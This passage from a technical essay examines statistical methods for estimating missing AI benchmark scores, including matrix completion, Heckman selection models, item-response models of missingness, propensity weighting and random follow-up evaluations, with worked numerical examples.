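To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random share of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the matrix. The median error was 4.63 percentage points. Using the benchmark's average as the prediction gave an error of about 10 points, and adjusting that average for the model's overall strength lowered it to about 8. On the larger August 2026 matrix, BenchPress's error was 4.43.

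These are good results for public data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that using different test software can change a score by more than 5 points, which limits how much predictions can improve. They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict each score from the model's other results and those of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points with the model and benchmark names hidden and 3.50 with them shown. The lower error may be partly because GPT-5.5 had memorized published results.

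An error of 4.6 percentage points matters more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Near 50% it equals 0.18 logits, but predicting 9.6% for a model that would score 5% is an error of 0.70 logits. Many of the missing scores in a staircase pattern would be near 0% or 100%.

In another experiment, closer to real use, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on earlier models, gave it a few of the new model's scores and used it to predict the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

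Part of this improvement is an artefact, because the revealed scores count as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores. With ten of them revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones, which explains its reported error of 0.5 points. The three models with more than 60 scores are a better guide, as ten revealed scores make up a small part of their totals:

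| Model | Scores in the matrix | Error with 1 known score | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

A few scores clearly help a great deal, but an error of 4 to 6 points after ten is more realistic than 2.57.

The age of the training models matters too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their models by release date and predicted the newest third from either the oldest third or the middle third, with three known scores for each target. The middle third gave significantly better predictions. Those models were closer in ability to the newest ones and probably shared more benchmarks with them. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, but either one makes it risky to fill in one end of a staircase from the other.

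Some evidence also suggests that filling in a whole sparse table before fitting another model to it can increase error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this with observational scaling laws, a 2024 method that predicts scores from a fixed set of well-covered benchmarks. The median error was 5.94 points when they filled only the gaps in the eight best-covered columns, and 12.17 points when they filled the whole table first.

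### When there are few models or few scores

Low-rank completion needs enough models to estimate its factors, and a single cohort may not have them. Helm and colleagues tested an alternative that uses the text of models' answers. It measures how similarly two models respond to similar questions, even if they never saw the same ones, and predicts a missing score from the five most similar models. They compared it with low-rank completion on two collections of results, leaving out every model from the target's own developer. The table gives mean errors in percentage points:

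| Collection | Models | Cells observed | Low-rank completion | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 93 | 50% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| HELM | 10 | 50% | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| HELM | 10 | 20% | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Every Eval Ever | 45 | 50% | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | 50% | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | 20% | 14.4 | 10.8 |

The models' answers helped most when scores were scarce, but even then the errors were large. These errors are averages, which a few very inaccurate predictions can raise, so they are not directly comparable with BenchPress's medians. The method also requires the models' answers, and most large leaderboards publish only scores.

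In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial matrices with many patterns of gaps. It fills a new table in one pass without further training. On an earlier BenchPress matrix of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, they predicted each model's other scores from its available scores on 15 chosen benchmarks. MatrixFormer's root-mean-square error was 0.91 standard deviations of the benchmark's scores, against 1.18 for a simpler method based on correlations between benchmarks. The simpler method was slightly better on a complete table of results for MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

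An error of 0.91 standard deviations is still large. It also sounds much worse than BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points, partly because squaring errors gives the worst misses a lot of weight, while their size doesn't affect a median. Both measures matter when filling a table for a capability scale, since a few badly wrong cells near a weak link can shift a whole cohort.

### Why these errors may not apply to the real gaps

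All these errors were measured on cells that someone had already chosen to fill. Saha and colleagues note that naturally missing entries have no known true value to check predictions against. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions are best when both the model and the benchmark have many scores and close counterparts in the matrix, and that weaker models are harder to predict than stronger ones. An old model's missing score on a new benchmark is likely to be especially hard to predict for all these reasons.

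The four-model example shows how a random test can understate the error. If we hide each observed score in turn and predict it from the average of the others in its column, the median error is 1 logit. On the four cells that are actually missing, the same method gives a median error of 2 logits.

BenchPress's test on 27 new models does not solve this problem. The test drops any hidden score that it can't predict from the earlier models, so it leaves out benchmarks that were too new for those models. It also never predicts an old model's score on a later benchmark. BenchPress rates how reliable each prediction is, and the median error was only 1.83 points for the 20% of cells it rated most reliable. But it learned those ratings from observed cells too. Its 90% intervals depend on new cells resembling the ones used to set the intervals' width, so they may be too narrow for the scores that are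 actually missing.

Comparing imputation methods by hiding known values and testing how well each method recovers them can mislead, even when data are missing at random. *How to rank imputation methods?* (Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet, 2025) gives an example with three independent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A row is more likely to be complete if its first variable is high, so that variable averages 0.67 in complete rows but 0.5 in the rows where it is missing. If an analyst hides its values in complete rows, a method that fills in 0.67 will beat one that correctly fills in 0.5. The complete rows of a score matrix belong to the most widely tested models, which may differ from the others in a similar way.

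The measure of error can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Näf and colleagues point out that squared error is lowest, on average, when every gap is filled with its expected value. Filling gaps this way makes variables look more closely related than they are, which biases later estimates of those relationships. In a score matrix, it would exaggerate how well one benchmark predicts another.

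### Hiding whole blocks

A better test hides scores in the same shape as the real gaps:

1. Look for observed cells far from the diagonal, such as scores of older models on later benchmarks. Choose a cohort of models and a group of benchmarks for which there are enough of them.
2. Hide the whole block at once. Also hide near-duplicates, such as a later edition of the same mathematics competition, if models in the real gaps lack those scores as well.
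3. Repeat every step of the method without the hidden scores, including any averages used for standardising.
4. Compare the predictions with the hidden scores in logits as well as percentage points, and keep the signs of the errors. Random errors in a block partly cancel, but predictions that are all 0.5 logits too high will make the older cohort look too strong.
5. Plot the errors against the number of years between the model's release and the benchmark's. If they grow with distance, the error in the emptiest corner is probably larger still.

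The shape of the missing block can change which method looks best. Saha and colleagues hid parts of a table of cigarette sales in 38 American states from 1970 to 2000. When they hid eight states from the same year onwards, synthetic difference-in-differences, a method designed for such tables, had an error of 10.0 packs per person and MatrixFormer had 10.2. When they hid 35 states from different years onwards, in a staircase pattern, synthetic difference-in-differences had an error of 16.1 and MatrixFormer had 13.2. This shows that a test with the wrong shape of gap can pick the wrong method, but not that MatrixFormer is the best choice for a capability scale, because cigarette sales are not benchmark scores.

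Block tests don't work on some tables. In the four-model example, hiding the older models' Link scores would disconnect the cohorts, and the table has no scores further from the diagonal to check against. Even in a large matrix, the old models with scores on new benchmarks may be unusual, since someone had a reason to keep testing them. Block hiding therefore tests how well a method predicts scores far from the diagonal, but it can't show whether developers withheld bad results.

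Holtdirk and colleagues ranked ten imputation methods both by how well they predicted the hidden answers and by how close they brought the estimated link with political ideology to its true value. When answers were missing at random, the two rankings largely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.83 for two measures of prediction. When the chance that an answer was missing depended on the answer itself, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.01. In that case, a method's predictive accuracy was little guide to the accuracy of its estimate, even though the researchers could check predictions against the true answers. An analyst with a real score matrix can't make that check, because the true values of the missing scores are unknown.

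### Using ranks instead

If the aim is only to rank the models, filling in missing scores may be unnecessary. Rank aggregation combines the models' order on each benchmark into an overall order. In the example, B beats A on Old, D beats C on New, and the order of all four models on Link is D, C, B, A. That order agrees with every comparison in the table.

Some ranking methods still fill gaps implicitly. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi et al., 2023) handles an incomplete ranking by averaging over all the complete rankings that agree with it, then adding up each model's positions. This places a model with a missing score in the middle on average, the same assumption made by filling with column averages. In the example, C and D each get an average position of 2.5 out of 4 on Old, although they would have come first and second. The totals then put B ahead of C.

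*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2025) avoids this by using a Plackett–Luce model, which estimates each model's strength only from observed comparisons. The method still needs links between cohorts, and withheld bad results can still distort the ranking. Ranks discard the distances between scores, so they can't show how fast models are improving.

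## Modelling why scores are missing

Calibration, imputation and ranking all give biased results when developers withhold bad scores, because each treats the published scores as a fair sample. Modelling the scores jointly with the pattern of missing scores can remove this bias if the model of why scores are missing is right, but the published table contains very little evidence about whether it is.

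### Two ways to split the problem

Let y stand for all the scores, published or not, and R for the pattern of gaps. Their joint probability can be split in either order:

selection model: p(y, R) = p(y) × p(R | y)

pattern-mixture model: p(y, R) = p(R) × p(y | R)

A selection model describes the scores of all AI models and how the chance of publication depends on the score. A pattern-mixture model describes published and missing scores separately, then combines them according to the share of scores in each group.

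In the earlier case, 60 of 100 models have published scores, which average 40%. A pattern-mixture model needs an assumed average for the other 40 models. If it is 25%, the overall average is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 25 = 34%. A reader who thinks 30% is more likely can easily redo the sum and get 36%.

A selection model can produce the same 34% average. Suppose that all 100 scores follow a normal distribution, and that the published ones have a standard deviation of 10 points. An overall average of 34% then requires a correlation of 0.76 between a model's score and its tendency to be published, and a standard deviation of 12.3 points across all 100 models. Most people would find it harder to judge whether 0.76 is reasonable than whether withheld scores are 15 points lower than published ones. But a selection model describes the decision to publish or withhold a score, so we can use facts about that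 decision, such as dates and prices.

Across a whole score matrix, almost every model has its own pattern of gaps, so too few models share a pattern to describe each one. It is more practical to group the missing cells by the reasons recorded in the audit and give each group an assumed shift from the calibration's predictions. The shift might be zero for tests that nobody has run yet and −0.5 logits for results that a developer probably withheld. An ordinary calibration in effect sets every shift to zero. The data can't determine the shifts, so a sensitivity analysis has to vary them.

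### Heckman's two equations

The best-known selection model is the one James Heckman published in 1979. Economists use it for problems like predicting loan repayment when a bank only sees repayment on the loans it granted. For a benchmark score in logits, the two equations are

score = slope × (ability − difficulty) + e

reporting index = g + u

The score appears in the table only if the reporting index is above zero. The number g combines the known factors that affect whether the cell is reported, such as the years between the model's release and the benchmark's. The error e is the noise in the score, with standard deviation s, and u is the unexplained part of the reporting decision, with standard deviation 1. Both e and u are normally distributed, and their correlation is ρ. If developers tend to publish scores that are better than expected, ρ is positive.

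The average error in the published scores follows in three steps:

1. Split e into a part that moves with u and a part that does not: e = ρ × s × u + v, where v is independent of u.
2. A score is published when u is greater than −g. The average of u in those cases is φ(g)/Φ(g), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at g and Φ is the area to its left. This ratio is called the inverse Mills ratio.
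3. Since v averages zero whether or not the score is published, the average error in published scores is ρ × s × φ(g)/Φ(g).

With a noise of 0.5 logits and a correlation of 0.6, the errors are:

| Chance of publication | g | φ(g)/Φ(g) | Average error in published scores, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 10% | −1.28 | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| 1% | −2.33 | 2.67 | 0.80 |

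For the developer that publishes only scores above 10%, ρ is 1. The formula then gives an average error of 0.61 for a model with an expected score of −2.5 logits, the same as the earlier calculation.

The analyst can fit the model in two steps. The first step estimates g with a probit regression that predicts whether each cell in the matrix is observed. The second adds the inverse Mills ratio for each observed cell to the calibration as an extra term, whose coefficient estimates ρ × s. Alternatively, the analyst can fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. Each missing cell then contributes log Φ(−g) to the log-likelihood, and each observed cell contributes the usual log-density of its score plus log Φ((g + ρe/s)/√(1 − ρ²)).

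In the four-model example, suppose again that the Link scores of models C and D are 0.3 logits too high, which makes the gap between cohorts 2.3 instead of 2. This time the cause is that their developers had an even chance of publishing, with a ρ of 0.75 and a noise of 0.5. Models A and B took Link at an evaluator that publishes everything, so their scores need no correction. With the right ρ, the correction removes 0.3 and the gap returns to 2. An estimated ρ of 1 gives a gap of 1.9. An estimate of −1 gives 2.7, which is further from 2 than the uncorrected 2.3, so a badly estimated correction can leave a larger error than no correction.

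### Why the model needs an outside variable

In principle, the shape of the published scores contains some information about ρ. The published scores should follow a normal curve if developers publish without regard to the score, and a skewed one if they favour high scores. But for the 100 models, a correlation of 0.76 gives the 60 published scores a skewness of only 0.20, while the sampling error of skewness in 60 scores is about 0.31. This method also assumes that the full set of scores is exactly normal, which nobody can check.

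Adding predictors such as ability and release date doesn't help if the same ones appear in both equations, because the inverse Mills ratio is close to a straight line over much of its range. It is 2.37 when g is −2, 1.53 when g is −1 and 0.80 when g is 0. If g depends on ability and difficulty, the correction term is then almost a weighted sum of the two, which is hard to separate from the scores' ordinary dependence on them.

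The model needs a variable that changes the chance of publication but has no direct effect on the score. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, or an instrument. Suppose one group of cells has a 95% chance of publication and a similar group has a 40% chance, for reasons unrelated to how well the models did. The inverse Mills ratios are 0.11 and 0.97. If the published scores in the 40% group are 0.26 logits higher after allowing for ability and difficulty, then ρ × s is 0.26 / 0.86, or about 0.30. The correction is 0.29 logits for the 40% group and 0.03 for the 95% group. With 50 published scores in each group and a noise of 0.5, the estimate of ρ × s would have a standard error of about 0.12, so the method is feasible with a moderate amount of data.

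*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* used simulated data to measure how much the outside variable matters. Half of the outcomes were missing, the true ρ was 0.9, and the noise was 0.5. In the regions where outcomes were observed least often, the two-step method with an outside variable had an average error of 0.002, and its 90% intervals contained the outcome 88.9% of the time. Without an outside variable, the average error was 0.78 for the two-step method and 0.58 for maximum likelihood, which estimated ρ as 0.14.

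The maximum likelihood intervals still contained the outcome 84.7% of the time in that second case, because the fit was so unstable that the intervals became very wide. An analyst who looked only at coverage would have thought the correction was working.

### Candidates for the outside variable

Cost mostly affects whether anyone runs a test, but the harmful selection happens later, when developers see their results and decide which to publish. Suppose developers run 90% of the cheap tests and 30% of the expensive ones, and publish the best 60% of the results in each group. The table will then contain 54% of the cheap cells and 18% of the expensive ones, but the published scores will be inflated by the same amount in both. A Heckman model with cost as the outside variable would therefore estimate ρ at about zero, despite the selection. Cost can also affect scores directly, for instance if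 an evaluator saves money by running a model at low reasoning effort.

Access through an API, the interface that lets outsiders run a model over the internet, is better in this respect. Outsiders who can run a model may publish a result that its developer would have withheld, but they may also use different test settings. Epoch AI explains its lower GPQA score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by such a difference, which would show up in a Heckman model as selective publication. API access also tends to end as models age, so the comparison should be between models released at about the same time.

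*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests two other candidates, page limits at publication venues and the release dates of datasets. Page limits may work for research papers, but company blog posts have none. Release dates strongly affect which scores exist, but they probably affect the scores too, since a model trained after a benchmark came out may have seen its answers. Using only benchmarks released shortly before or after a model's announcement would reduce this problem. The announcement might include a benchmark released a week earlier but can't include one released a week later, and neither is likely to have been in the training data.

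The strongest candidate is a leaderboard that tests models on a fixed schedule and publishes every result. If it covers all models released up to the end of June, a model released in early July misses the round for a reason unrelated to its score. The analyst still has to check that the leaderboard's settings match the developers', using models that both have tested. A leaderboard with good coverage may make the Heckman model unnecessary, because the analyst can look up how the models did on the tests their developers left out.

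### A tendency to be tested

Psychometricians usually take a different approach, because students who skip questions tend to skip more than one. Colm O'Muircheartaigh and Irini Moustaki proposed a model of this kind in 1999, and in 2005 Holman and Glas, in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, turned the idea into a procedure for assessing how far an analyst can ignore the missing answers. It fits one item response model to the answers and another to whether each answer exists. For a score matrix, the additional equation would be

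log-odds of being observed = T − B

Here T is the model's tendency to be tested, and B is higher for benchmarks that few evaluators run. The fit jointly estimates ability, T, and the correlation between them across models. If the correlation is zero, the likelihood splits into one factor for the scores and one for the gaps, and the analyst can ignore the gaps. If it is positive, the fit uses a model's coverage as evidence about its ability.

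The evidence from coverage makes little difference to the ability estimates of well-tested models. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the benchmarks' difficulties are known, and ability has a correlation of 0.5 with the tendency to be tested. If a model's tendency to be tested is one standard deviation above average, its expected ability before any scores are counted is 0.5 logits above average. This raises the final estimate by 0.13 logits if the model has one score, 0.07 if it has two, and 0.02 if it has seven, which is about the average number of scores per model in Ho and colleagues' data.

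A staircase causes a more basic problem, because a single tendency to be tested can represent how many benchmarks a model takes but not which ones. In the four-model example, every model has taken two of the three benchmarks, so all four have the same tendency to be tested. The fit would show no relationship between testing and ability, even though the older models took only the easier tests and the newer models only the harder ones.

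Release dates have to enter the model in two places. The equation for the gaps needs a term for the years between the model's release and the benchmark's:

log-odds of being observed = T − B − b × (years between releases)

The equation for ability needs a separate average for each cohort, for the reasons given in the discussion of shrinkage. The remaining correlation between ability and T then shows only whether the more widely tested models within a cohort are also stronger. *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, by Glas, Pimentel and Lamers, covers models of this type with covariates, and the dates would be included as covariates.

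Separate averages work only if each benchmark behaves the same way in every cohort, as Jewsbury and colleagues point out for groups of students. A link benchmark that appeared in the newer models' training data violates this condition, and modelling why scores are missing will not correct the problem.

### What educational tests have found

Exams have two kinds of unplanned gap. Students omit questions they have read, and they run out of time before reaching others. The rough equivalents in AI evaluation are results that developers withhold and tests that nobody has run yet. Pohl, Graefe and Rose (2014), in *Dealing With Omitted and Not-Reached Items in Competence Tests*, note that there were no clear guidelines on which method to use for such gaps in exam data.

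*Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* cites Rose, von Davier and Xu (2010) as evidence that a poor treatment of omitted answers can change the ranking of countries. That study, *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, compared model-based methods with the two treatments that most international studies used: counting omitted answers as wrong, which is equivalent to entering zeros in a score matrix, or treating them as missing.

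Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, tested the approach by estimating the properties of questions for a computerised adaptive test, a task much like calibrating benchmarks. In their simulations, treating nonignorable gaps as ignorable significantly increased estimation errors. Adding an item response model for the gaps solved most of the problem.

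That success depends on why the scores are missing. In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker simulated three conditions. Whether an answer was missing depended on the answer itself in the first, on a general tendency to omit in the second, and on both in the third. They compared counting omissions as wrong, ignoring them and modelling them, and no approach gave unbiased estimates under all three conditions. Counting omissions as wrong worked only in very specific cases.

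The latent-tendency model assumes that, once ability and the tendency to be tested are known, whether a score is missing does not depend on whether it was unusually good or bad. This is a serious limitation for AI scores, because the assumption fails when a developer withholds a result for being disappointing. The latent-tendency model can correct for famous AI models being tested more often, but not for developers publishing only their better results.

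Köhler, Pohl and Carstensen point to another assumption, that a single tendency explains all the missing scores. This is doubtful even for students, and probably more so for AI models. Developers mostly announce results on different benchmarks, so a model can have a high tendency to be tested on the benchmarks its own developer prefers and a low tendency to be tested on those that other developers prefer.

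### Weighting scores by their chance of being observed

Inverse-propensity weighting gives each observed score a weight of 1/p, where p is the chance that the score would be observed. A score with a 25% chance of being observed gets a weight of 4, because it represents itself and three similar scores that are missing. The method requires a model of which scores are missing, but not of how the missingness relates to the errors in the scores.

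Suppose ten weak models would average 20% on a benchmark and ten strong ones would average 60%, so the true average is 40%. The weak models each have a 20% chance of being tested and the strong ones an 80% chance. If two weak and eight strong models are tested, and they are typical of their groups, the plain average is 52%. The weights are 5 for the weak models and 1.25 for the strong ones, which gives

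(2 × 5 × 20% + 8 × 1.25 × 60%) / (2 × 5 + 8 × 1.25) = 40%

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, since two scores now make up half of it. The usual formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 6.4 scores instead of 10. When scores are missing at random, a calibration with free abilities and the right response curve doesn't need this correction, so the weights would only add noise.

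Tobias Schnabel and colleagues applied these weights to recommender systems in 2016, where people mostly rate things they chose for themselves. In 2019 Wei Ma and George Chen studied how to estimate the chances from the pattern of gaps by assuming that the table of chances has a low-rank structure. A smooth staircase can have such a structure. For example, if the log-odds of being observed fall with the square of the years between releases, the table of log-odds has a rank of only 3.

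*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses weights for arena-style leaderboards, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Popular models appear in far more comparisons than others, so the method weights each comparison by its chance under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. The paper's guarantee assumes that every possible comparison has an actual chance above some fixed fraction of its chance under uniform sampling. An arena can meet this condition by occasionally pairing any two of the models it hosts.

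Weighting each observed score by the inverse of its chance of being observed works well only if every cell has a reasonable chance, and nobody can arrange that for a score matrix that covers many years. GPT-3, from 2020, could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so evaluators have little reason to test it on a 2026 benchmark that requires an AI agent to work through a long task. Suppose 500 such cells each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being observed. There is a 95% chance that none is observed, and the weighted estimate then contains no information about them. If one is observed, its score gets a weight of 10,000, which is 20 times the weight that all 500 cells should have together.

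Software may not reveal the problem. Suppose a regression estimates a 50% chance of observing a score when the model and benchmark are the same age, and the log-odds fall by 1 for each year between them. At six years the chance is 0.25%, so the weight is 404. The program will report this weight even if the matrix has no score to apply it to. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but adds no scores for models and benchmarks that far apart in age. In the four-model example, the chance that an older model took New is zero, so any estimate of the missing scores has to come from the response model.

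Even when every cell has a reasonable chance of being published, weights can't correct for selection on the score itself, and they can increase the error. In the table of Heckman corrections, published scores are 0.06 logits too high when the chance of publication is 90% and 0.53 too high when it is 10%. With 100 cells of each kind, the matrix would contain about 90 scores of the first kind and 10 of the second, and their average error would be 0.11. Weighting gives the two groups equal influence and raises the average error to 0.29. Weighting also made results worse in the simulations in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*. In the rarely observed regions, ordinary neural-network intervals contained the outcome 64.4% of the time, but weighting by the exact chances of observation lowered this to 43.1%.

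*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) provides a real example with no extreme weights. It measured how faithful models' written reasoning is, first on all problems and then on only those answered correctly. The true figure, from all problems, was 50.7%, while the correctly answered problems gave about 58%. Weights based on the chance of a correct answer, predicted from the number of reasoning steps, lowered the estimate to 56.4%, and a more flexible prediction lowered it to 55.5%. The remaining error probably arose because selection also depended on things that the number of steps does not capture. A lack of similar cases was not the obstacle, since the largest weight in the first version was only 3.83.

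### Using other benchmarks to recover withheld scores

Low-rank structure can sometimes replace an outside variable. Aude Sportisse and colleagues have studied when this works for values that are missing because of how high or low they are. The basic idea is to run a regression backwards.

Suppose the same 100 models all have scores on a second benchmark too, from a leaderboard that publishes every score. The 60 models with published exam scores average 40% on the exam and 55% on the leaderboard. The other 40 average 43% on the leaderboard. Among the 60, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their correlation is 0.8.

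Ordinary imputation predicts exam scores from leaderboard scores. Its slope is 0.8, so it estimates the withheld scores at 40 + 0.8 × (43 − 55) = 30.4%. This is too high because the 60 published exam scores include too many from models that did better on the exam than their leaderboard scores would suggest.

Predicting leaderboard scores from exam scores avoids the problem. If only the exam score decides whether it is published, then among models with the same exam score, the published ones are a fair sample. The regression is

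leaderboard score = 23 + 0.8 × exam score

For the 40 models that average 43% on the leaderboard, this implies an average exam score of (43 − 23) / 0.8 = 25%. The overall average is then 34%, compared with 36.2% from ordinary imputation and 40% from the published scores alone.

The method depends on the developer deciding whether to publish the exam score based on that score alone. If a developer is more willing to publish a poor exam score when its model tops the leaderboard, the backward regression is biased too. The relationship must also stay linear below the range of the published scores, which is a risky assumption when developers have withheld nearly all the low ones. Finally, at least one benchmark must be free of selection. No benchmark covers every model from GPT-2 onwards, but an independent leaderboard may cover nearly all the models in a single cohort, so the method is best suited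 to finding withheld scores among models of the same period.

### Attempts on AI benchmark scores

Hardly anyone has applied these models to AI benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their matrix over-represents popular models and benchmarks, which violates the uniform sampling that the usual matrix-completion guarantees assume. They accept this because they want only approximate predictions. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* seems to contain the only selection model of benchmark scores from 2025 or 2026, and no latent-tendency model of these scores appears to exist yet.

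The data came from the last public snapshot of Papers with Code, a site that collected results from research papers until it closed in 2025. For each task, the paper used the eight datasets with the most reported results. It used the dataset and the same method's performance on the other datasets to predict both each score and whether that score was reported. Most of the fits ended at a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, which tends to happen without an outside variable.

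The other fits give opposite directions of selection. For models with results on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the estimated correlation for reporting a relabelled version called ImageNet-ReaL was 0.87, with an uncertainty of 0.09. This would mean that researchers tended to report results that were better than expected. For machine translation, the estimate was −0.90, which would mean that they preferred to report disappointing results. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the more plausible positive estimate isn't reliable either. The paper presents the exercise as a warning about method rather than an estimate of selective reporting.

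## Choosing which missing evaluations to run

Running some of the missing tests can refute an implausible estimate of selective reporting, which the published table alone cannot do. Unlike a student who has left school, an AI model often remains available for years, so anyone with access can give it the tests it missed. A few dozen well-chosen runs can answer questions that statistical modeling of the missing scores cannot.

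### Following up a random sample

Survey statisticians have used this idea since Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed it in 1946. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the original design, in which researchers mailed questionnaires and then sent interviewers to a sample of the people who had not replied. Each interview represented several non-respondents, and the combined estimate was unbiased as long as everyone in the follow-up sample answered.

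Take the earlier case of 100 models, 60 of which have published exam scores averaging 40%. An evaluator picks 10 of the other 40 at random, runs the exam on them and finds an average of 25%. Each of the ten stands for four models, so the overall average is

(60 × 40% + 10 × 4 × 25%) / 100 = 34%

If scores among the 40 have a standard deviation of 10 points, this estimate has a standard error of only 1.1 points. The ten runs measure directly what a selection model would have to infer from a barely detectable skew in the published scores.

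The follow-up can be much smaller than the original data. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey with about 53,000 replies but response rates of only 27% and 39% in its two states. The researchers drew 1,300 non-respondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%. Statistics agencies still use this approach. *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports that the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two rounds.

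*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which following up only some of the missing cases is enough, using medical records of patients who left their health plan before a study ended. Given what the analyst already knows about each case, the choice of cases to follow up must not depend on the missing value, and every missing case must have some chance of selection. A random draw meets the first condition if the evaluator completes every selected run. Withdrawn models violate the second, so the result applies only to models that someone can still test.

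### A procedure for a score matrix

1. Set a closing date for the matrix, then list every gap that someone can still fill, with the reason recorded in the audit. Neusy and colleagues advise closing the first round before drawing the follow-up sample, because late replies make an unbiased estimate difficult.
2. Group the gaps by reason and by the number of years between the model's release and the benchmark's. Draw some at random from each group and record the chance of selection.
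3. Save the calibration's prediction for each of these gaps before running anything.
4. Run all of them and publish every result.
5. Average the errors in each group, in logits and with their signs. This average estimates the shift that a pattern-mixture model has to assume.
6. Spend the rest of the budget on gaps that would make good links. Add these scores to the fit, but leave them out of the averages in step 5, because nobody chose them at random.

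Twenty random runs in a group are often enough to detect a shift. If single predictions miss by about 0.7 logits, the average error over twenty runs has a standard error of 0.16, so a shift of −0.5 logits would be easy to detect. The runs should cover many models and benchmarks, because a badly estimated benchmark difficulty affects every prediction for that benchmark.

It is better to draw a small sample of missing evaluations and run all of them than to draw a large sample and run only some. In simulations with business survey data, Neusy and colleagues found that the smallest follow-up sample that used up the budget came close to minimising bias and error. If an evaluator draws 100 missing evaluations and runs only the 30 easiest, the scores in that sample are again not missing at random.

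A shift in the averages can come from developers withholding bad results or from a faulty link. Rerunning a random sample of the published evaluations helps to distinguish these causes. In the version of the four-model example where developers published their best runs, a typical rerun of model C on Link would give 0.5 logits instead of the published 0.8.

### The information in one question

Runs chosen as links should tell us as much as possible about abilities and difficulties. For a single right-or-wrong question, statisticians measure this with the Fisher information:

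information = slope² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The formula gives the information about ability if the difficulty is known, and about difficulty if the ability is known. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the information peaks at slope²/4, where ability equals difficulty and p is 50%.

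With a slope of 1, a question at 50% carries 0.25 units of information and a question at 2% carries 0.0196, about 13 times less:

| Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Standard error from 100 questions, in logits | Chance of no correct answers in 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | almost none |
| 12% (model B on New) | 0.105 | 0.31 | 2% |
| 5% (model A on New) | 0.045 | 0.47 | 23% |
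| 2% | 0.020 | 0.71 | 55% |

Testing a very weak model on a very hard benchmark therefore provides little information about the benchmark's difficulty. A model with a 2% chance of answering each question correctly would score zero on a 30-question mathematics competition more than half the time, and the evaluator would learn only that the test was hard for that model.

Estimating slopes requires a different choice of models. A model that scores exactly 50% on a question gives no information about the question's slope, because the curve passes through 50% at that point however steep it is. If both slope and difficulty are unknown, a standard criterion favours a set of models in which half score about 18% on the question and half score about 82%. *Optimal item calibration for computerized achievement tests* warns that sampling test takers around such ideal points is not optimal, but someone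 with only five old models to choose from can still use the points as a rough guide.

### Model B or model A on New?

Suppose we can afford one more run in the four-model example, on a 30-question version of New. If each existing score has noise of 0.5, the gap between the cohorts has a standard error of 0.50 logits. Running B on New would reduce the standard error to 0.43, and running A would reduce it to 0.45. The difference is small because most of the noise comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular benchmarks, which the number of correct answers does not affect.

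B is still the better choice. A has a 23% chance of scoring zero, and a score of zero has no finite logit. B's score also depends less on the exact shape of the curve. If lucky guesses gave every model a floor of 5% on New, an analyst who didn't account for the floor would place A 0.75 logits too high relative to New, but B only 0.37 too high.

In theory, running C on Old gives as much information as running B on New, since C would score 88%. But C came out after Old and may have trained on its answers, while B came out before New existed. Running old models on new benchmarks therefore gives links that are unusually free of contamination, unless the new benchmark reuses older public problems.

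One run won't expose a bad link, though. If training had raised the newer models' Link scores by 0.4 logits, the fit would predict −2.4 for B on New instead of −2. The difference between prediction and result has a standard error of about 1 logit, so a 0.4-logit error would go unnoticed, and refitting would lower the estimated gap only from 2.4 to 2.3. Detecting the error would take several such runs, on more than one new benchmark.

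### What gets in the way

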